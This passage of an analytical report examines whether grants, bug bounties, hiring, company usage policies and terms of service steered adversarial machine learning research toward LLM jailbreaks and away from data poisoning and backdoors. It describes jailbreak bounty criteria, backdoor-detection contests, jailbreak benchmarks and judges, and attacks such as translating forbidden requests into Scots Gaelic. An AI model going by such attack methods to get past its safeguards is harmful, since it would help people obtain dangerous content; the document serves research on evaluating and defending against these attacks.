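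The institute's larger fund, the Alignment Project, launched on July 30, 2025, and asked instead for contributions from learning theory, information theory and the cognitive sciences, offering up to £1 million per project and sometimes more, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. In February 2026 it awarded its first grants, to some 60 projects in eight countries. The fund then stood at more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and a second round was due that summer, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

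The fund therefore had more than five times as much money as the Challenge Fund, and its portfolio was to include cryptography and computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are to compute, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. These are among the most theoretical subjects in computer science. A mathematician who proves guarantees about small changes to images might still struggle to get a grant, because certified robustness isn't the same as alignment theory. But sponsors of AI safety do pay for theory, and they include OpenAI, one of the companies accused of wanting only jailbreaks.

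### What the bounties pay for

Anthropic and OpenAI define a universal jailbreak similarly, and both pay for one mainly where the potential harm is greatest. When Anthropic expanded its bounty program in August 2024, it described a universal jailbreak as a way to consistently bypass safety measures across a wide range of topics. It offered up to $15,000 for one in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard it had not yet released.

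OpenAI set a more exact test in 2025. It offered $25,000, half the current top reward, to the first person to write a single prompt that got answers to all ten of its questions about dangerous biology and chemistry, starting from a fresh conversation and without setting off its moderation system.

Neither company was paying these sums for getting a chatbot to swear or give bad legal advice. Most of the attacks in a typical jailbreak paper would earn nothing, because they work on some requests and fail on others. If researchers chose topics mainly to win these bounties, we would expect many papers on a few biological questions and fewer that report an average success rate across hundreds of varied requests.

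The bounties also take up little of each person's time, and a doctoral student could hardly plan a thesis around one. In Anthropic's first test of a new safeguard, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours, or about 16 hours each, trying to find a universal jailbreak, and none succeeded. Anthropic then opened a public test in February 2025 and paid a total of $55,000 to the four people who passed every level. That total was barely more than the smallest grant Open Philanthropy typically offered.

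There are rewards for work on poisoning and backdoors. In October 2023, Google published bug bounty criteria that covered backdoors in its own models and attacks that manipulate their training data, provided the model's output is used to change something in a victim's account or data. Researchers have also run contests to find planted backdoors. The Trojan Detection Challenge at the 2022 NeurIPS conference offered $50,000 in prizes, as much as OpenAI now pays for a universal jailbreak. In a 2024 contest described by Reese and colleagues, teams tried to reconstruct the triggers of 16 backdoors in an image classifier so that people could recognize them. The organizers kept only four of the triggers secret.

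None of these quite matches the jailbreak bounties, in which a company invites strangers to attack a product that millions of people use. Such a bounty would be awkward to offer for poisoning, because anyone who wants to show that Google's training data can be poisoned has to poison it, which could harm other users, and may then wait months for Google to train the next model. A jailbreaker knows within seconds whether the attack worked and is the only person who sees the result.

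A company could get around this by planting backdoors in a copy of its own model and paying outsiders to find them. Because it would know which backdoors it had planted, judging would be easier than for jailbreaks, where people disagree about what counts as harmful. The TrojAI tests show that this can be done with small models. A company that never runs such a contest on its largest models may be neglecting backdoors, or it may doubt that outsiders could find them without the model's weights, which companies guard closely.

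### Why researchers changed employers

In a March 2025 post, Carlini explained why he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic after seven years at Google. He planned to continue his research on adversarial machine learning there, at first for a year. He disagreed with DeepMind's leaders about security and privacy research, including how freely to publish it. He thought people at Anthropic cared about the safety problems that worried him and would let him work on them.

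By his own account, Carlini moved to protect a research agenda he already had, so his move isn't a simple case of a company hiring someone and changing what they study. Employers may still have influenced the field, because a company that makes publication difficult affects which results other researchers can build on.

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling future, more capable models, left in May 2024 and soon joined Anthropic. He complained publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. He listed adversarial robustness among the subjects that deserved more of the company's attention. For someone in his position, an employer's appeal was partly the computing power it could offer, which poisoning researchers lack.

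Eric Wallace's career better fits the claim that hiring distorted research priorities. At the University of California, Berkeley, he co-wrote papers on poisoning language models. He then joined OpenAI, where he was the lead author of a 2024 paper on teaching models to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources, a defense against prompt injection. A critic could say that OpenAI moved him from poisoning to a problem with its own products. But he had published on attacks through a language model's input in 2019, while still in academia, so he may have been returning to an earlier interest.

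A few cases like these can't show the average effect of hiring. People mostly notice the moves of famous researchers, who can often choose both their employer and their topic. Hardly anyone notices the students who studied jailbreaks to improve their job prospects and were not hired.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI companies hire 30 of 100 students who wrote about jailbreaks and 15 of 100 who wrote about poisoning. Jailbreak researchers would be twice as likely to be hired, even though anyone could find several poisoning researchers who got good jobs. This gap alone wouldn't prove that hiring had changed what students study. They might not have known about it when they chose their topics, or the companies might have preferred the jailbreak students because they were better programmers.

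A useful study would cover every recent graduate in the field, including those who were not hired. It would record what each had published before applying, and test whether students at universities with close links to companies were more likely to change topics after the companies began hiring. Job advertisements would also show whether companies asked for experience with jailbreaks in particular or with security in general.

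### Did the papers come before the money?

A grant can't have caused a paper finished before the grant existed, unless the researchers expected the money. Comparing the dates of grants and papers is therefore an easy test of the claim that funding distorted research priorities.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | DARPA calls for work on robustness, and IARPA introduces TrojAI |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
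| 2023 | Papers on attacking large models surge |
| 2024 | GARD winds down, and TrojAI holds its last rounds |
| August 2024 | Anthropic offers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak |
| April 2025 | Applications close for Open Philanthropy's $40 million call |
| July 2025 | The Alignment Project opens |
| July 2026 | OpenAI raises its top reward to $50,000 |

The surge began before Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, and papers funded by the call would have taken time to appear. Open Philanthropy allowed about two weeks to answer a first inquiry, recommended six weeks for writing a full proposal, and aimed to decide about two months after that. Individual projects would typically last from six months to two years. Someone who applied on the last day might have received a decision in August 2025 and finished a six-month project in February 2026, about three years after the surge began.

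The 2025 call and the bounties therefore can't have started the turn to jailbreaks, but they may have prolonged it. Testing that would require estimating how fast the number of jailbreak papers was growing before 2025, then checking whether growth sped up relative to other topics once the funded projects were done. The funding was large enough to matter. If Open Philanthropy had divided its $40 million evenly among the 21 areas, jailbreaks would have received about $1.9 million, enough for 19 projects at $100,000 each.

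The test is weaker for smaller or less visible funding. OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for safety research in December 2023, and before then companies could offer researchers jobs, internships and free use of their models without publishing a call. Researchers may also have guessed in early 2023 that ChatGPT would attract funding. If they chose to study jailbreaks for that reason, the prospect of money would have influenced their papers even though the papers came first. Only the researchers' own accounts, or records of what they were promised, could settle that.

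Backdoor research is a more plausible example of funding influencing the field. Reese and colleagues describe the subject as in its infancy when IARPA's TrojAI program began and as an established field by the end. Researchers had already demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers by 2017, but the growth came while IARPA was paying for the work and supplying test models. The subject could also have grown without IARPA, since far more people were using models that someone else had trained. Still, the timing fits a funding effect better than it does for jailbreaks, and the money went to the side of the field that critics say was neglected.

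### Who paid for the jailbreak papers?

If company money caused the turn to jailbreak research, researchers on public or university money should have turned to it less. Comparing the two groups would test this fairly directly, but nobody appears to have done it. The acknowledgements in a few papers can at least show whether public funders paid for such research.

Funding and hiring did distort research priorities in adversarial machine learning. Four researchers at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute wrote *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* with Canadian government money, and the work cost little by the standards of the field. They attacked four openly available models, the largest with about four billion parameters, and left bigger commercial models for later. The 2023 paper that introduced the automated attack GCG, an earlier and much more influential example,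 acknowledges support from DARPA, the US Army's research office and the National Science Foundation, and computing power from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

These two papers are only examples and can't represent hundreds of others. They also don't provide a comparison with researchers free of outside influence, because public funders have priorities of their own, such as AI safety in the Canadian case. A paper with no acknowledgement isn't a clean comparison either, since its authors may have had a company internship or free access to a model that they didn't mention.

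A better comparison would use people who narrowly missed a grant, as Myers did in medicine. Open Philanthropy is well placed to do this because it asked every applicant for a 300-word expression of interest, which records what they planned to study before any grants were made. Suppose that two years later jailbreaks made up 60 percent of the winners' papers and 50 percent of the papers by applicants who just missed out. The grants would then explain about ten percentage points of the winners' share. If the applicants who missed out had instead gone back to poisoning or certified robustness, the effect would be much larger, and it would be reasonable to say that the call had changed what the winners studied.

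## Whose definition of harm the jailbreak benchmarks use

An attack counts as a jailbreak only if somebody has defined the output it produces as harmful. Researchers usually take that definition from a benchmark, a fixed set of forbidden requests with a method for scoring the answers. Most well-known benchmarks start from the usage policies of companies that sell language models, so those companies could influence jailbreak research without funding any of it.

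### Where the categories come from

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench alongside the automated attack GCG. The benchmark contains 500 harmful pieces of text and 500 harmful instructions, on themes such as threats, misinformation, discrimination and cybercrime. To avoid a debate about what a model should be allowed to produce, the researchers chose content that most models with safety training already refused when asked directly, and expected to adjust the set as developers changed their prohibitions. Public agencies funded the paper, so company money isn't needed to explain why it adopted companies' rules, although two of the six authors worked at Google DeepMind.

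In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) relied on company policies more directly. They had GPT-4 summarize the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then used the summary as a guide to write 510 requests that they judged would violate laws or widely held norms. They also tied their seven categories to recent discussion of regulation and to lawsuits against AI companies, and 100 of the requests are for copyrighted material. They left out requests that many people might make for good reasons, such as how to insert DNA into a virus, because students and researchers with that question plausibly far outnumber attackers.

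*JailbreakBench* (2024) has ten categories of ten requests each, chosen with reference to OpenAI's usage policies. Of the requests, 55 percent are original, 18 percent come from AdvBench, and 27 percent come from HarmBench and a related dataset. Early choices about what counts as harmful therefore carried over into later benchmarks.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepInfra, and kept six categories that all five policies forbade and that the latest models refused. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) merged the policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft into 16 categories, and noted that the policies differed between companies and were changing quickly.

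The newest of these benchmarks comes from MLCommons, a consortium that makes benchmarks for AI systems. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) took their eleven categories from AILuminate, a safety standard developed by a working group from several organizations. They know of no other established jailbreak benchmark that uses such a standard as its baseline. The authors include employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm as well as academics, so companies still have a say in the project.

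| Benchmark | Role of company policies | Categories that overlap with law | What the authors decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, by Zou and colleagues | Indirect: content that models already refused | Cybercrime, illegal suggestions | The themes |
| HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues | Summary of four policies as a guide | Cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, copyright, illegal activities | The requests, and which ones to drop as too often innocent |
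| *JailbreakBench* | OpenAI's policies as the reference | Malware, fraud | 55 percent of the requests |
| StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues | Only categories that five policies all forbid | Illegal goods, non-violent crimes, violence | 70 percent of the requests |
| *JailbreakRadar* | Five policies merged | Crimes involving children, which the authors left out of the test | How to merge the policies |
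| MLCommons v1.0, by Maple and colleagues | Indirect: company staff took part | Violent, sex-related and non-violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons, intellectual property | Which categories of the standard to test |

### From a request to an attack success rate

Most jailbreak papers produce their attack success rate in the same way:

1. The researcher chooses requests that the model is supposed to refuse.
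2. The attack rewrites each request or adds text to it, and the researcher sends the result to the model.
3. The model responds, up to a length that the researcher has set.
4. A judge marks each response as a success or a failure. The judge may be a person, a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", or another language model.
5. The researcher divides the number of successes by the number of attempts.

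A company's definition of harm can enter a benchmark through the choice of requests and through the judge's instructions. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) lists seven jailbreak studies with different criteria for success. One used Meta's safety policy in its judge and another used OpenAI's. The others looked for things like a direct reply to the request or the absence of a refusal.

A policy change can alter an attack's measured success rate even if the model is no more dangerous. Suppose a benchmark has 100 requests, 20 of them for sexual fiction about adults. An attack gets answers to 16 of those 20 and to 24 of the other 80, so its success rate is 40 percent. The developer then decides to allow such fiction, and the model answers all 20 requests without any attack. The attack still gets answers to 24 of the 80 requests that remain forbidden, but researchers who keep the old list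 will now measure a success rate of 44 percent, and researchers who drop the 20 requests will measure 30 percent.

Souly and colleagues found that one jailbreak test set included a request for ways to get high on marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places, and that GPT-4 readily answered it. A judge that counts any answer as a success would credit an attack for this one, even though the attack wasn't needed.

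Judges can disagree about identical responses. Maple and colleagues note that there is no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some studies count any response that doesn't refuse, some require a real attempt at an answer, and some require a response that achieves the harmful purpose. If 60 of 100 responses avoid a refusal, 40 attempt an answer and 15 would actually help a criminal, the attack's success rate is 60, 40 or 15 percent, depending on the definition.

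Souly and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge changes jailbreak scores. They collected responses from four models to 60 forbidden requests, using 17 jailbreak methods. They paid five people to rate 1,361 of the responses from 0 to 1 and used the median rating for each. On average, a search for refusal phrases scored the responses 0.484 higher than people did, while the HarmBench judge, a language model trained for the task, scored them only 0.013 higher. Switching from the HarmBench judge to the phrase search would therefore raise the average score of the same responses by about 0.47.

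The phrase search also ranked the jailbreak attacks badly. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking, so attacks it rated highly tended to be ones that people rated poorly. The HarmBench judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.819. A researcher who used the phrase search to choose which attack to improve would often have chosen a bad one.

Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum length of a model's response could change the jailbreak success rate by up to 30 percent when the judge looked for set phrases. Earlier papers didn't use a standard length, so their results weren't comparable.

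Judges are still unreliable. In tests against human labels, the judge that Maple and colleagues selected in 2026 missed 16.4 percent of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones. They then used it on eight models and reported that the share of harmful responses rose from 11.08 percent without attacks to 18.65 percent with them. At the earlier error rates, the judge would have flagged at least 37.9 percent of all responses. It must therefore have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the main test, perhaps because clear refusals, which are easy to judge, were more common there. This makes it difficult to correct the published results using the published error rates. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the results as precise, but think the judge is good enough for ranking models against one another.

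### What a successful attack gives the attacker

Some attacks with high success rates give the attacker nothing useful. Souly and colleagues describe a paper that reported succeeding against GPT-4 43 percent of the time by translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic. The paper included the beginning of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the complete answers contained no usable information about explosives.

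"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" introduces its own score for the usefulness of a response. A judge rates how specific and how convincing each response is, and both ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The score is the average of the two, or 0 if the model refused. The score doesn't directly test whether the answer is correct, so a detailed, plausible recipe that fails could still do well.

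Souly and colleagues also ran two experiments that isolated the effect of jailbreaks on a model's abilities. In both, jailbreak-style rewriting of requests made the model significantly worse at answering them. An attacker who wants help breaking into a website needs a model that can still write good code after the jailbreak.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this loss. It took questions with known answers, including biology questions and school mathematics problems, made the model refuse to answer them, and then checked whether the answers obtained through jailbreaks were right. In one test, a standing instruction made LLaMA 3.1 70B refuse. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost.

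Suppose a model gets 80 percent of the questions right before a jailbreak, and 60 percent of those it answers right afterward. The tax is (80 − 60) / 80, or 25 percent. If the jailbreak gets an answer 90 percent of the time, the attacker gets a correct answer to only 54 percent of the questions, although a standard paper would report a success rate of 90 percent.

With this design, nobody has to judge how harmful an answer is. But as Huang and colleagues point out, mathematics and biology questions may not resemble what criminals ask. A jailbreak that ruins a model's arithmetic might do less damage to its ability to write a fraudulent email.

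A correct answer may also be of little use to an attacker who could have found it elsewhere. A HarmBench author spent 10 minutes searching Google for answers to 20 randomly chosen requests from each of three sets. The author found answers to 50 percent of the AdvBench requests, 55 percent of those from another older set, and none of the HarmBench requests that came with detailed background material. The test used one searcher and only 20 requests per set, but it suggests that many successful AdvBench jailbreaks add little risk in deployment.

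Mazeika and colleagues count a response as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the attacker asked, even if the code it wrote doesn't work. They have good reason to, because they want to measure a model's safeguards separately from its abilities. If a weak model tries to write malware and fails, a stronger model with the same safeguards might succeed. This approach is therefore better than Souly and colleagues' measure for judging a safeguard but worse for judging present danger. Problems arise when a paper uses Mazeika and colleagues' measure to make a claim about danger.

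The MLCommons judge marks a response as a violation if it gives practical help or treats the harmful act as acceptable. A response that endorses a violent crime but offers no help would therefore be a violation, but it would score near 0 on Souly and colleagues' benchmark. A company worried about its reputation would care more about that response than someone trying to prevent violence would, though a model that endorses violence could do harm in other ways.

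### Does a successful attack help the defenders?

Jailbreak researchers often justify publishing attacks by saying that developers can use them to improve models. In July 2026, Zhou, Lu and colleagues tested whether the most successful attacks are the most useful for improving models, in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*. They measured how often each of ten categories of attack worked on Llama-3-8B, a small open model. They then used examples from one category at a time to show the model how to resist attacks, and measured how safe it became against a range of attacks.

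The rankings of attacks by success and by usefulness had a correlation of only 0.215. Adding computer-generated text to the end of a request had the highest success rate, 62 percent, but ranked seventh for usefulness. Role-play attacks never worked on the undefended model, yet ranked second for usefulness. Getting the model to avoid the language of refusal ranked second for success and first for usefulness.

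This is weaker evidence than it sounds. With only ten categories, a correlation of 0.215 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. The drop from first to seventh place in usefulness was also small, from 0.904 to 0.846 on a 0-to-1 scale. The result comes from one model and one kind of defense, which shows the model examples of attacks without training it further.

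Another of their experiments had more mixed results. On a different small model, they compared ways of choosing a few attacks to build a defense from, and scored the result for both safety and willingness to answer harmless questions. Without a defense, the model scored 0.196.

| How the attacks were chosen | Score with two attacks | Score with four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest success rates | 0.572 | 0.861 |
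| At random (average of five choices) | 0.618 | 0.534 |
| Zhou and colleagues' method | 0.854 | 0.940 |

With two attacks, choosing the most successful was slightly worse than choosing at random, but with four it was much better. Success rate therefore seems to be an unreliable but not worthless guide to usefulness. If the finding holds for larger models, a sponsor who pays only for high success rates will sometimes pay for the wrong attacks. Zhou and colleagues didn't study what sponsors pay for.

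### Have academics adopted the companies' concerns?

The benchmarks support part of the charge that academics adopted the companies' view of what matters. Souly and colleagues excluded any category of harm, however serious, that even one of the five companies permitted. Zou and colleagues tested only what models already refused. These benchmarks can show that a company fails to enforce its rules, but not that the rules are too narrow.

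A usage policy also governs what a company's customers do with its product. Someone who plants false data on a website for developers to copy isn't a customer, so a list of requests based on usage policies leaves that attacker out. This may be the most important way developer-defined harm favors jailbreaks over data poisoning, and it doesn't require anyone to have intended that result. Maple and colleagues explicitly exclude poisoning, attacks on models that use tools, and attacks over several turns of conversation, but describe these exclusions as limits on the current release.

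Zhou, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Jailbreaks*, argue that the usual benchmarks miss the harm from wrong answers to innocent questions. Their example is a person who asks whether an umbrella would let them fly and gets a persuasive yes. They wrote 413 such questions in 22 categories, including health and engineering. They also cite AIR-Bench, which is based on regulation as well as company policies and covers many objectionable topics that existing jailbreak datasets were found to lack.

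Many of a chatbot's wrong answers involve no attacker, so they fall outside adversarial machine learning. Zhou, Yang and Wang bring wrong answers into the field by imagining an attacker who secretly changes the chatbot's instructions so that it misleads users. That would be a security problem, but whether it deserves as much attention as jailbreaks depends on how often attackers do it.

MLCommons left out the category of medical, legal and financial advice for a related reason. AILuminate allows a chatbot to give such advice if it adds a disclaimer, and Maple and colleagues reasoned that someone who uses a jailbreak has already chosen to ignore disclaimers. That makes sense if the user is the attacker, but it doesn't account for a patient who trusts bad advice because someone else has tampered with the chatbot.

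None of this shows that company money shaped the benchmarks. Copying a published policy is easy and saves researchers from defending their own list of harms, so academics without a sponsor would have reason to do it too. Nobody appears to have tested whether benchmark authors with company funding choose different categories from those without it.

### Why use company policies at all?

Much of what the policies forbid is harmful by almost anyone's standard. Legislators drawing up their own list would also include chemical and biological weapons, computer crime and the sexual exploitation of children. Maple and colleagues describe child sexual exploitation as the only one of their categories whose content has no lawful purpose. For all these subjects, it matters little whether a researcher took the category from a policy or a statute. The charge is stronger for insults, sexual content and disinformation,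 where the law varies and companies have their own reasons to be strict.

Copyright is harder to classify. Infringement is illegal and harms authors and artists, but it also creates legal risk for the companies. About a fifth of HarmBench's requests concern copyright. A critic could see this as a corporate priority, but a novelist whose book a chatbot reproduces would probably welcome the testing.

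Shared policies also make results easier to compare. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different ways of evaluating attacks in earlier papers, so nobody could tell which attack was best. Souly and colleagues used only what all five companies forbid, to avoid lowering a model's score for following its own developer's rules. But researchers could get the same benefit from any shared list. MLCommons shows that a working group can write one, and such a group could include members from outside the industry.

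The strongest defense of using developers' definitions of harm is that developers have to enforce their own rules, and outsiders should check whether they do. If a company tells the public that its chatbot won't help with fraud, an academic who shows that it will is holding the company to its word. The company's policy is the right standard for this purpose, and the benchmarks may follow it too loosely, as the speaker at ICML in 2025 complained. Researchers are slow to replace old lists of questions, and in 2026 Huang and colleagues were still using 520 from AdvBench to train a judge.

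## Company money, model access and academic independence

Companies' usage policies shape the jailbreak benchmarks, but companies also deal with academics directly. They award grants, lend out models and computers, set the legal terms for testing their products, and hire many of the graduates. Any of these could change what academics study or, as a separate problem, what they are willing to publish.

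### Influence on topics and influence on findings

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Cigarette makers set up a research council in the 1950s, and by 1986 it was claiming credit for more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 papers. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that much of this research was good. But most of the money went to subjects other than the effects of tobacco on health, and the lawyers who usually controlled it rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine is addictive. A biologist with one of these grants could report every result honestly while the field learned little about cigarettes. Peer review doesn't catch this kind of influence, because reviewers only see the papers that people write.

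A company could distort research priorities in adversarial machine learning by paying so many academics to study jailbreaks that few were left to study poisoned training data, even if every jailbreak paper were accurate. If it instead pressed an academic not to publish a successful jailbreak, it would distort the findings but not the choice of topic. The complaint about research priorities is about topics, so evidence that academics publish freely doesn't answer it.

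Kirkham (2022), in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, names grants, careers and company-controlled data as sources of influence, along with companies sponsoring conferences and supplying reviewers. Grants, careers, data and legal terms are the four main routes by which companies could influence research on attacks.

| Route | Possible effect on topics | Possible effect on findings |
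|---|---|---|
| Grants | Academics propose what the company wants to fund | Academics soften results to keep the money |
| Access to models and computing | Academics study what the company lets them run | The company withdraws access after a bad result |
| Legal terms on testing | Academics avoid forbidden tests | Academics hold back results for fear of a ban or a lawsuit |
| Prospects of employment | Students choose topics that employers value | Students avoid criticizing a future employer |

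Kirkham points out that a company can influence research with a small grant. A university might top up a modest grant from Facebook into a full doctoral scholarship, so Facebook helps choose the thesis subject while paying only part of the cost. Public funders also tend to favor proposals with a company as a partner. Microsoft was a partner on more than £340 million of funding from the UK's main council for engineering research. Because a government grant may already reflect a company's interests, it is harder to test whether company money distorts research priorities by comparing company-funded researchers with publicly funded ones. Kirkham's paper is an argument rather than a study, so it can't show how often companies gain influence in these ways.

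### Professors with company funding

The best-known figure on company money in AI research comes from Abdalla and Abdalla, who found that 58 percent of AI ethics faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received it. They searched computer science professors' websites for grants or awards from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. They counted professors as AI ethics faculty if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

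That definition covered 49 professors, 33 of whom had published enough information to be classified. Of those 33, 19 had received money from one of the companies at some point in their careers. The share among all 49 is between 39 percent, if none of the other 16 had taken company money, and 71 percent, if all of them had.

Abdalla and Abdalla write that these professors "are looking to Big Tech for money", but their definition doesn't support the present tense. It would count a single award from ten years earlier, even one made before the professor took any interest in ethics. Their tables also weaken the result. Among all professors who worked on AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding had received company money, which is also 58 percent. So the companies appear to have funded AI researchers in general rather than ethics researchers in particular.

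Of the 33 ethics researchers, 32 had some financial tie to the companies, counting past jobs, internships and support during graduate school. If adversarial machine learning is similar, comparing researchers with and without company ties would be almost impossible, because hardly anyone would have none. Comparing people before and after a particular grant would make more sense.

Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that the companies intend to influence academics. Lawsuits forced the tobacco industry to release the documents that revealed its motives, and technology companies have faced nothing comparable. They also warn that the four universities they studied are elite, so the percentages don't describe academics in general.

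### Reliance on company models

Academics can depend on companies without taking their money. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) drew 100 papers at random from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language processing, and recorded which models, datasets and earlier results each paper relied on. Eighty-seven used at least one pretrained model, and companies produce nearly all such models. Companies published 13.3 percent of the papers in the field's main archive that year, but more than three times that share of the works the 100 papers relied on.

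This probably overstates the reliance. Aitken and colleagues counted a paper as company work if even one author worked for a company, and 44 of the 100 papers they studied met that test. If 44 percent is the fairer baseline for a leading conference, companies' share of the important citations looks only modestly high.

Jailbreak researchers rely on companies even more directly because they study the companies' products, but scientists who study the health effects of smoking also rely on a company's product. This reliance matters if the company influences the questions researchers ask, and Aitken and colleagues say explicitly that their figures don't prove this. They write that proof would require showing that reliance on companies changed which questions researchers asked, perhaps by comparing periods or subfields with more and less company involvement. In adversarial machine learning, one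 could compare research on jailbreaks with research on certified robustness, but the two subjects also differ in cost and difficulty.

*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) compared a decade of academic and company papers across AI. Academics wrote the vast majority, but papers with a company author received significantly more citations and more attention online. Companies could therefore influence what academics read, and perhaps what they study next, without funding them.

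Färber and Tampakis also describe an earlier analysis by Hagendorff and Meding, who searched 10,000 machine learning papers from 2015 to 2019 for fashionable terms, including "adversarial". Such terms appeared in academic papers about two years later than in company papers. The word "adversarial" doesn't necessarily indicate work on adversarial machine learning, because it is also in the name of generative adversarial networks, a kind of image generator that was very popular in those years. Academics may have copied the companies, or both may have responded to the same discoveries, with the companies getting there sooner because they had more computing power.

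In another study they describe, Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers were more likely to leave universities for companies if they worked on deep learning or had a higher average impact. If companies hired jailbreak researchers in the same way, universities would at first have fewer people working on the topic. Academic work on it would grow only if enough students took it up in the hope of following those researchers into companies.

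### What safety and ethics researchers say

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (August 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They wanted to know why so few people in the field run studies with human participants, so company money came up only in passing.

The survey respondents rated how much various obstacles had affected them, from 0 to 4. Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, and the effect on their careers 0.93. One interviewee couldn't run a study that would have cost $300,000 after losing a major grant. Another put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000. There is a similar gap in cost between poisoning and jailbreak research.

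Despite the low average for careers, the effect on a few people, especially students, may be strong. One doctoral student described pressure from an adviser rather than a company. The adviser just wanted better benchmark scores, so the student planned to make the thesis look like ordinary AI research while fitting in the work the student thought important.

Several interviewees doubted the rigor or neutrality of company research. One said companies have a business incentive to make their models look extremely robust, a complaint about findings rather than research priorities. Two others worried more generally about commercial influence on the field. Only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry, and the researchers recruited mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI, so the interviews can't show how common these views are.

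In their discussion, Bo and colleagues come closest to the charge that funding shapes which topics researchers choose. They argue that the wording of a funding call shows which methods the funder values, and that technical wording discourages people from even drafting proposals for human studies. Their examples are OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the British government's Alignment Project. If they are right, a call for jailbreaks could discourage other proposals in the same way, but they didn't test whether any researcher had changed a proposal.

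None of these studies measured adversarial machine learning. They make it likely that company ties are common among its researchers, at least at elite universities, and that cheap experiments have an advantage over expensive ones. They can't show how much company ties affect researchers' choice of topic, because none compared the topics of similar people with and without company money. Abdalla and Abdalla's data also end in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, which is another reason not to apply the 58 percent to jailbreak researchers.

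### Disclosure

A better study would need authors to disclose who funded their papers. Aitken and colleagues had to rely on authors' employers because papers didn't consistently list their funding, and they want language processing conferences to require funding disclosure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a scoring system for safety papers that gives full marks for disclosure only if authors name all funding and relevant conflicts of interest. Authors would also have to describe any special access that an independent researcher repeating the work wouldn't have. Disclosing access matters for jailbreak research because a company can give a researcher free use of a model without awarding a grant.

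It is unclear how many jailbreak papers would meet this standard, but someone could score a few hundred of them fairly quickly.

Authors can also have a conflict of interest over what the field should study. Three of the people behind *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, work for Irregular, a company that attacks and evaluates models for AI developers and governments. The agenda's recommendations include detailed specifications for high-end red-teaming. Its disclosure statement acknowledges that the recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services. They may still be good recommendations, since people who test models for a living are well placed to notice what the tests miss.

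### Terms that forbid jailbreaks

In early 2024, a researcher who jailbroke a leading chatbot was usually breaking the company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited such work. The companies could close a researcher's account or even sue. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarized images. Losing an account can also halt a researcher's other projects that use the same model.

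These terms discouraged jailbreak research, so they are a poor explanation for its growth. A student who jailbreaks ChatGPT risks a ban, but usually needs no permission from OpenAI to poison a small model on a university computer. Jailbreak papers multiplied anyway, perhaps partly because OpenAI, according to Longpre and colleagues, often enforced its policy loosely.

The access terms may have had more influence on which jailbreaks people studied. Longpre and colleagues say researchers have an incentive to work on less important risks, and might choose fairly harmless attacks over dangerous ones, or text over images, to avoid trouble. This is direct testimony that the terms can influence topics, but it comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. Those discussions left out people who had given up on safety research because of the terms, so they could understate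 the problem.

Some companies give selected researchers deeper model access or free credits. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances, and say that researchers without connections sometimes heard nothing back. A company that selects applicants this way could favor topics it likes, or people it expects to be friendly, without rejecting any papers.

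### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company wouldn't sue people who did research in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize their accounts, offer independent review of requests for access, and let researchers appeal suspensions. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and stop if they came across other people's private data.

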